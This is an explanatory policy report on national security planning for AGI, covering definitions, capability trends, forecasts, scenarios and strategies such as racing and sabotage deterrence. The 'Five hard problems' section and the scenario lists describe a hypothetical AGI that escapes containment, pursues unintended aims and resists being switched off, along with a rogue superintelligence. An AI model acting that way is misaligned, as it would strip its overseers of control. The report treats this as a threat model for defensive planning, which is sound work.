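# National security planning for a world with AGI: defence, critical infrastructure and AI-enabled threats

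## What AGI means for national security, and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and people disagree about how close the newest systems are. AGI matters to governments for security as well as economic reasons, because an AI that could do expert work in programming, biology or military planning would help armies and intelligence agencies, and would help criminal gangs just as much if they obtained it.

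National security planning prepares a state for dangers before they arrive. Planners assess threats by judging who could do harm, by what means, and how likely they are to try. They then choose capabilities, such as weapons, trained units, spare transformers, or a team that can rebuild a hospital's computers. A warship or a rebuilt power grid can take many years to get from decision to use, so planners commit money today against the threats they expect a decade from now.

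Much of what national security planners protect is civilian. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, health care, finance and communications, whose failure would endanger a society. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. Since no defence stops everything, planners also want resilience, the ability to keep essential functions going through a shock and then recover. Where the future is unclear, they look for no-regret measures, which are worth taking whether or not AGI arrives soon. They also agree in advance on signposts, observable events that would show an assumption has to change.

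AGI fits badly into this routine because nobody knows when or whether it will come. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argue for planning anyway, because a government that assumes AGI will not come risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, began a programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years.

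### Three ways to define AGI

The most common definition of AGI is based on breadth. Mitre and Predd define it as human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly describes human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. This definition is hard for planners to apply because AI improves unevenly. Bengio thought machines had already reached human competence in language while they were still poor at deliberate reasoning. It is unclear how many skills must reach human level, and which humans should be the comparison. Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable", so it would give planners poor warning.

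Another approach defines AGI by one skill, AI research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself. The current term is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Bengio explains why this skill might matter more than the rest. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Once training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the model at once. If each copy worked as well as a laboratory's best few researchers, the laboratory would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of new staff, who could speed up work on the next model. Some experts Bengio cites think the step from AGI to something far beyond it could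 take between a few months and a few years. This definition focuses on the event that would leave a government the least time to react. However, it would also count a system that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at other tasks, such as running a supply depot.

The third approach defines AGI by its effects on the world rather than by its inner abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans, "at the touch of a button". This works as a definition, though he did not offer it as a formal one, and it may be the most useful of the three for planners. They can see, without settling whether the model is "really"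 general, that a million such programmers could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the effect first. Effects also depend on things outside the model, such as how many chips its owner has to run it on.

### What Washington now calls "super intelligence"

Superintelligence is a level above AGI: AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have used the word in roughly this sense since the 1990s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made it familiar, defining it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "across virtually all domains" (quoted in Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*).

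In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a subsequent executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, reports and policy documents. The order gives the term the existing US legal definition of "artificial intelligence", which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition covers even a program that recommends films. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition, so the meaning may change again.

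The State Department has told its diplomats to use the term "super intelligence" in all communications, according to an email obtained by the Associated Press and cited in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* gives the example of a government report on the risks of super intelligence, which readers could take to mean today's chatbots, more autonomous agents or a hypothetical machine cleverer than any human. These call for very different defences, so an allied planner reading an American document from late 2026 has to work out from the context which one it means.

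### Five hard problems

Mitre's testimony drew on a paper he and Predd had published a month earlier, in February 2025. In it, they sort the dangers of AGI into five problems.

They call the first "wonder weapons". AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, and with it a first-mover advantage, which is the lasting lead that can come from building or using a technology first. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that its owner could strike once and leave the victim unable to strike back in kind.

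Systemic shifts in power are slower and may matter more. Mitre notes that, historically, adopting a military technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it. AGI could also tilt old contests, such as the one between hiding forces and finding them. Even if no weapon changed hands, an armed force that depends on concealing its units would lose ground to a rival whose AI could pick them out from large volumes of sensor data.

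The third problem is the empowered non-expert, with AGI acting as a "malicious mentor" that guides an amateur through making something dangerous. Mitre's example is virulent malware. He adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks the practical barriers are falling too, partly because of AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human input.

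Artificial entities are AI systems that behave as actors in their own right. Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers meant to contain it and operates across the internet, pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In the extreme case, it resists being switched off.

Instability, the last of the five, can arise without a working AGI, because states' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities. A government that believes a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead may build up arms or strike first, even if that belief is wrong.

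Mitre suggested judging the next US National Defense Strategy by how it deals with each problem on the list. The rubric covers all five together because addressing one can make another worse. In a later interview with RAND, he gave two examples. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes perfect sense if a government cares only about keeping the lead, but it might spur China to race, which would worsen the instability. A moratorium until scientists can control the technology would deal with the rogue machine, but would risk letting another country turn AGI into a weapon. He said a sensible strategy should "not over-optimize for any one".

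Bengio reached much the same view by his own reasoning, and he gives an example from AI research. Guardrails that stop an AI from causing harm need an AI that is good at predicting harm. Better prediction also makes AI more capable, so sharing that research worldwide could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. One threat on his list is not directly covered by RAND's five problems. He warns that a company, faction or government might use superintelligence to take power in its own country. RAND's rubric also gives the five problems no weights or probabilities, so planners can use it to find a strategy that overlooks one of them, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

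### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the "50% time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

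By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR can only measure a model if the set includes tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest. METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. When a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 16 hours in May, the set had almost no tasks hard enough to measure it.

On 20 November METR published a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the headline figures reached the public second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double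 ten times between the approval and delivery of a three-year defence programme, a thousandfold increase. Few people would expect the trend to hold that long, but even five doublings would be a thirtyfold increase, and the threat the programme was designed for would have changed considerably.

Time horizons are easy to over-interpret. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability, and that the tasks are software tasks, so a long horizon does not mean the model can do most things a person does in the same time. A power grid operator has no use for a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can quietly try again may find it good enough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute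 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The models fall furthest short on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A similar weakness shows in everyday use. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, Noam Brown, one of its researchers, advertised that $20 a month now buys a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it bad at working out what the user wanted. This weakness is a real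 gap under the breadth definition of AGI.

Figures from inside the companies are lower than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The 50% mark is therefore at a few hours in OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps prove the famous charts mislead, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and, as OpenAI warns, staff may give agents different work as the models improve. But real work is messier than a test, so the lower number is probably the better guide to what an agency could get out of these systems this year.

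OpenAI's data also come nearest to measuring AGI by its effect. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from half a day. The quality of that work is very uneven. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, so they are still far from matching a million programmers in the top 1 percent. OpenAI's staff also said that the key ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people.

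Self-improvement is the remaining area, and the one that changed fastest. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold. It then let METR spend eleven weeks examining internal data.

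METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's overall estimate as a doubling of the pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic now says, in the filing for its stock-market flotation, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted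 report, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

The Indian Express notes that human researchers still control the process and use the models largely as assistants, so none of this amounts to a machine that builds its successor alone. The doubling applies to skills that are easy to measure. The most striking number in the report, that users of the best internal model feel twelve times as productive, comes from informal polls and interviews. The case for acceleration relies on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single step at Mythos.

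This last detail is uncomfortable for governments because it means the public record can lag behind what a company already has running. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. Security planners can hardly dismiss that argument, because the details that would give a government early warning are also the ones a rival state would most like to read.

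## Setting planning assumptions when the timing is unknown

A defence ministry cannot see most of what AI companies know about their own progress, but it still has to put dates in its plans. Published forecasts for something like AGI range from 2027 to the late 2040s, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of AI and partly because they use similar words for different events.

### What the forecasters are predicting

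The best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It defines its milestones by the choices an AI company would make. An "automated coder" exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Both could arrive well before AGI under the breadth definition.

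*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After seeing new METR data, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

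By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that. The new method made their dates only slightly earlier.

Days after METR published its estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They wrote the post in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors.

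Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor. In July, METR (2026) converted one to the other using a Cobb-Douglas function, a simple economic model of output that needs more than one input. If researchers spend a share β of their time coding, and AI multiplies their code output by M but does not help with their other work, research speeds up by a factor of M^β. When coding takes half their time, an eightfold gain in code output speeds up research by √8, or about 2.8 times. The formula understates the speed-up by ignoring AI's help with other work, but overstates it by assuming that extra code can make up for shortages of other inputs. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double the pace of research in this example.

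Other forecasters give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These dates are four years apart because the questions are worded differently. The latest date comes from a survey of published AI researchers, cited in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), who gave a 50% chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047. That is a far higher bar than a superhuman AI researcher, and the survey came out in January 2024, before almost all of the recent acceleration.

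The sharpest current dispute is about which data to believe. Naam trusts figures from inside OpenAI and Google more than benchmarks, which favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published the same detail. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies heavily on what METR found inside Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they cover, so planners should probably give some weight to each until Anthropic publishes task data like OpenAI's.

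### The case that AI spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the best-known case that AI will change society gradually. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work before they see much benefit. Factories took roughly forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs to suit the motors. Adoption is slowest in uses where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, and they doubt that restricting who has AI would work.

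One reply is that AI needs less new equipment than electricity did. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a 2030 in which AI has barely improved since 2026 but change is still rapid, because people can use AI through phones and connections they already have. Software development offers some evidence of this. METR (2026) tried to repeat its 2025 experiment on how AI affects experienced programmers, but reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

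The AI Futures Project titled its reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Slow adoption is much less of an obstacle to the project's milestones, because a company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or ministries to change.

For security planners, the strongest reply to the "normal technology" view is that attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders. Criminal gangs have no regulators or legacy IT systems to slow them down, and one capable gang is enough to shut a hospital. If utilities and hospitals adopt AI slowly while their attackers adopt it quickly, they would be worse off than if both adopted it quickly. So the "normal technology" view may be right about the economy without giving defenders much more time.

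### What the date does to a ten-year programme

The table shows how much the choice of forecast affects the chance that AGI arrives before a programme delivers anything. It assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived, and that the median wait is m years. The probability that AGI has not arrived then halves every m years, so the probability that it arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The two medians in the table are only illustrative.

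| Time from approval to delivery | Median wait of 4 years | Median wait of 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 41% | 8% |
| 10 years | 82% | 25% |
| 20 years | 97% | 44% |

Even the forecaster who expects AGI later should worry about a one-in-four chance that it arrives before a new warship enters service. The two forecasters do disagree, however, about whether the specification for a three-year programme should account for AGI.

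A constant yearly chance spreads out a risk that the AI Futures Project thinks is concentrated in the next year or so. The formula also implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and that years without it give no reason to revise the forecast. But if a planner starts by giving the two medians equal weight and five years pass without AGI, the slow forecast should then carry about 67% of the weight. Finally, AGI arriving early does not make every programme useless. Spare transformers keep their value whoever disables the old ones, whereas a submarine designed to hide from today's sensors might not.

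### Planning with several futures

Scenario planning lets planners avoid choosing a single date for AGI. They describe several futures that differ in important ways, then ask how a policy would perform in each. Pavel and colleagues developed eight such scenarios for RAND. They drafted them from the literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The scenarios vary by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. The team chose them for their impact and did not claim that any was likely.

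| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The useful part of each scenario is its list of assumptions. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, export controls on chips fail, and criminals and corporations obtain systems as good as any state's. The Corked Bottle assumes that AGI stays expensive and that an accident is bad enough to produce a treaty but happens early enough for the treaty to work. The United States and China both sign the treaty, and both cheat on it. The two scenarios in which the United States succeeds differ on whether AI favours attack or defence. In the coalition scenario, neither has an advantage,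 so the United States and its allies spread the technology widely. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control.

Every scenario in RAND's set assumes that AGI is possible and would be transformative, so none tests a plan against AI that stops improving. Pavel and colleagues admit that the scenarios may reflect the blind spots of their interviewees, who were mostly AI experts. The second axis measures American power, which is of limited use to a planner in Canada or Poland whose main worry may be dependence on the United States.

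The Canadian exercise asked a broader question. On 26 March 2025 CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. Their background paper used three uncertainties for 2030: how far capabilities have advanced (five levels), whether people can reliably control AI (yes or no), and how many actors are at the frontier (many, two or one). That makes 30 combinations, and the organisers kept five:

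- AI Stall, where capabilities barely improve but controllable AI spreads everywhere.
- Precarious Precipice, where AI is powerful and mostly controllable but short of AGI, and a sudden jump remains possible.
- Hypercompetition, where two or more actors control superintelligences.
- Hyperpower, where one actor does.
- Rogue superintelligence, which nobody controls.

The organisers dropped AGI as a separate case because they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost at once. That is a big assumption for an exercise meant to explore uncertainty. If AI stays around the human level for five years, which a chip shortage could cause, none of the five scenarios will describe the planners' situation.

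Precarious Precipice has also dated quickly. It expects agents to complete technical tasks that take an expert hours or days by 2030, but on METR's tests they were already doing so by the end of 2026. A set of scenarios from CFG, a European think tank, includes a plateau in which models still "fumble basic reasoning tasks" in 2026. In late November of that year, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI could still plateau, but planners should update the dates in either set before using it.

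*AI National Security Scenarios* justifies its focus on extreme futures by arguing that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make having no plan irresponsible. This is a good argument for having a plan, but it does not establish how much to spend on one.

### Writing signposts that change a decision

Scenarios become less useful over time unless someone checks which one is happening. Pavel and colleagues borrowed from assumption-based planning, a method RAND published in 1993. In this method, planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, identify those that could fail during the plan's life, and choose signposts that would show them failing.

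A usable signpost includes an observable event, a source, a threshold and the decision that follows. "Monitor progress in AI research" has none of these. A better version would be "If an outside evaluator with access to company data finds that AI is tripling the pace of AI progress, the ministry will, within 60 days, reopen the specification of every cyber programme due after 2029." People can argue about where to set the threshold, but an official can tell whether it has been crossed and who has to act.

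Forecasts make poor signposts because they can shift within months. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed superintelligence back to 2034, but by November the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are not all the same milestone, and some of the apparent swing comes from misreading the AI 2027 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, had suggested treating it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", so 2027 was never the group's median. Still, a ministry that tied its budget to the headlines would have reversed course twice in under two years.

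Direct measurements are steadier, though each has a weakness:

- **Engineering output.** Epoch AI uses AI judges to estimate how much work contributors do each day on a public code repository. The share of contributor-days with unusually high output rose from 7.3% at the end of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone can follow it, but Epoch AI has no comparison with engineers working without AI.
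- **Pretraining progress.** OpenAI has published the improvement over time in its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and has asked other companies to do the same. It wants to use this to pace development. Perplexity is hard to translate into danger, and the figures come from the companies.
- **Controlled experiments.** These give the clearest evidence of cause, until people refuse to work without AI. METR's trouble with its programmers suggests that this signpost may fail just when the change it was meant to detect is under way.

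It is safer to use several with different weaknesses, and to agree in advance what happens if one stops working.

### Watching rivals

States also need signposts for tracking other states' AI progress, because a mistaken belief about a rival's lead can itself be dangerous. Satellite photographs of data centres and their power lines and cooling plants allow a rough estimate of computing power, but they don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. The AI Futures Project has proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power, which would help if a rival agreed to them.

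Chip supply changes more slowly than algorithms do, so it is easier to forecast. Analysts can track a country's chip imports, smuggling networks and progress in photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Better algorithms can still surprise analysts because they get more out of the same chips without appearing in customs records.

Research papers show what a rival's scientists are working on, and sometimes a sudden halt in publication shows more. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a halt in publication is weaker evidence today.

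Espionage can provide information about a rival's intentions and unreleased models that the other methods cannot. But its findings are the hardest evidence to share with allies or parliament, and the rival can plant false information. In RAND's Corked Bottle, where each side suspects the other of cheating on a treaty, governments resort to indirect signs such as scientific breakthroughs and sudden changes in economic growth. The rival may have had the system for months before those signs appear.

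More information may not always reduce tensions. In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could enhance strategic stability. The title suggests that ending uncertainty is valuable. But learning for certain that a rival is six months ahead could also persuade a government to act.

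### Testing whether a measure is no-regret

A short calculation can identify no-regret measures. Suppose a measure costs C and is worth B₀ if AGI does not arrive during its working life and B₁ if it does. If both B₀ and B₁ are larger than C, the measure is no-regret, and planners don't need to agree on when AGI will arrive. If only B₁ is larger, the measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of AGI arriving during its working life is above (C − B₀) / (B₁ − B₀).

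In an invented example, backup systems that let hospitals work offline cost 100 million over ten years. They would save 60 million from ordinary ransomware, and 460 million if AGI enabled criminals to mount much better attacks. They are not a no-regret measure, because they lose 40 million if AGI does not arrive in that time. AGI would add 400 million to the savings, so the break-even probability is 40/400, or 10%. Under the constant-chance formula, any median wait below about 66 years gives a probability above 10%, so the planner with a median of 4 years and the one with a median of 24 should both buy the systems. Even CIGI's 5% in five years comes to just under 10% over ten, which is almost break-even.

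B₁ is the less reliable estimate, because nobody has seen an AGI-enabled crime wave and a department seeking funding has an incentive to assume a large one. B₀ is easier to check against past losses. Calling a proposal no-regret without giving a figure for B₀ leaves out the most important part of the test.

Planners also have to check whether a measure would do harm in some futures. Promoting rapid AI adoption is one of CIGI's main recommendations for its AI Stall scenario, but in its Precarious Precipice scenario, adopting AI too extensively creates new weaknesses in critical systems. Sharing advanced AI widely among allies helps in RAND's coalition scenario but could be disastrous in the New '90s scenario, where AI favours attackers. Stronger cyber defences are a much better choice because they help in both of CIGI's scenarios without AGI.

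### Two ways to get it wrong

Some governments plan for a single future, as Britain did after the First World War. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. In 1928 it made the ten-year period roll forward automatically, and it dropped the rule only in 1932. The original assumption was reasonable, but renewing it without checking whether it was still true did the damage.

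A planning assumption about AGI could be wrong in either direction. A budget that assumed slow progress would commit most of its money to fixed specifications, with no decision point before delivery. If it instead assumed AGI in 2027, it would cancel long programmes to pay for an emergency, leaving a gap in the 2030s if the emergency did not come. The sign of either error in a strategy document is a single date or "baseline" that is used in every chapter and never questioned. Zvi criticises both plans that need more time than AGI in 2027 would allow and plans with no fallback if AGI does not arrive that year.

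Governments may wait for certainty about when AGI will arrive because waiting looks more responsible than acting on an assumption. A government that does this promises to "monitor developments" and commission a review, without saying what finding would lead it to act. It funds studies and pilot projects but nothing that takes years to build. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces could take. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Pavel and colleagues quote, blamed such failures on a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

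Governments can set short deadlines for planning even when they don't know when AGI will arrive. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends that the report launching a European preparedness plan be finished within about six months, because AGI may be near. This deadline would do little harm if AGI turned out to be further off. For larger commitments, a ministry can pay for design work and suppliers now and delay the full purchase until a signpost is reached. This costs more than buying everything at once, and finance ministries will object to the extra cost every year that AGI does not arrive.

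## Choosing a national strategy

A government that has written down its assumptions about AGI still has to decide what it is trying to achieve. It can race for the lead, threaten to sabotage a rival that pulls ahead, agree to slow down, work with rivals on shared dangers, concentrate on surviving the transition, or keep its options open for as long as possible. Two RAND papers sort such strategies into archetypes. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) drew up six in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, because they thought the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed useful steps but did not amount to a national strategy. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (Chessen, 2026) counts seven, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions and has its own "pathology". It is useful to compare the strategies by their assumptions,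 because that is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Racing for the lead

The aim of racing is to reach AGI before China does and turn the lead into lasting military and economic power. This strategy is the closest to current American policy, which gives companies room to build quickly and restricts the chips that China can buy. The Atlantic Council's Commission on AI argues for a broader kind of leadership, in which the United States would take adoption as seriously as new models, build up AI in allied countries, and keep a national scorecard that shows where the country is falling behind.

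Racing to build AGI makes sense if coming first is decisive. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed this wanted a more aggressive response to AGI, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the reasoning behind this belief. Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. The leader could use its AI to interfere with rivals' projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

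A lead matters more when research speeds up. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months. If research runs at twice its old pace, roughly what METR found inside Anthropic, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. At twenty times the old pace, it would equal five years, and the country behind would have good reason to be frightened. So the premise looks weak at the pace measured so far, but could look much stronger in a year or two.

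Even a state with a large lead in AI has to turn it into capabilities it can use. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out a framework for how either superpower might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. Either could lose influence, because several obstacles can keep a state from converting a good model into geopolitical power. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that companies and academics using commercial models will make most security-relevant discoveries, and that these will reach America's rivals soon afterwards. It says the government needs a "conversion machine" that can assess a breakthrough and field something based on it in the short time before rivals do the same.

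In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that many advantages will also take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things. He expects AI to improve so unevenly that neither side is ahead in everything. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a leading power will still depend on other countries for resources, and will have to cope with slow adoption and social upheaval at home.

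These obstacles would matter least in cyber attacks, where the weapon is software and needs no factory. A decisive lead is therefore possible, but a strategy that assumes one carries a large risk.

Racing goes wrong when a government treats the lead as an end in itself. It can spend heavily on frontier models that its own ministries barely use, and frighten its rivals for an advantage that lasts a few months. China may be pursuing a different goal. Experts at a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against describing the competition as simple or symmetric. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese companies usually settle for "good enough" models and compete on price and reach. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

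### Deterring a rival by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power, and conclude that other states would act to prevent this.

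*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in Time, summarises the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If China were about to build an AI that could improve itself, the United States would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control the result, so Washington might threaten cyberattacks on the data centres involved. China and Russia would reason the same way about an American project. If every state expects sabotage in response to a bid for dominance, the threat may deter all of them from trying. The article combines MAIM with efforts to keep advanced chips away from dangerous actors and with support for AI at home.

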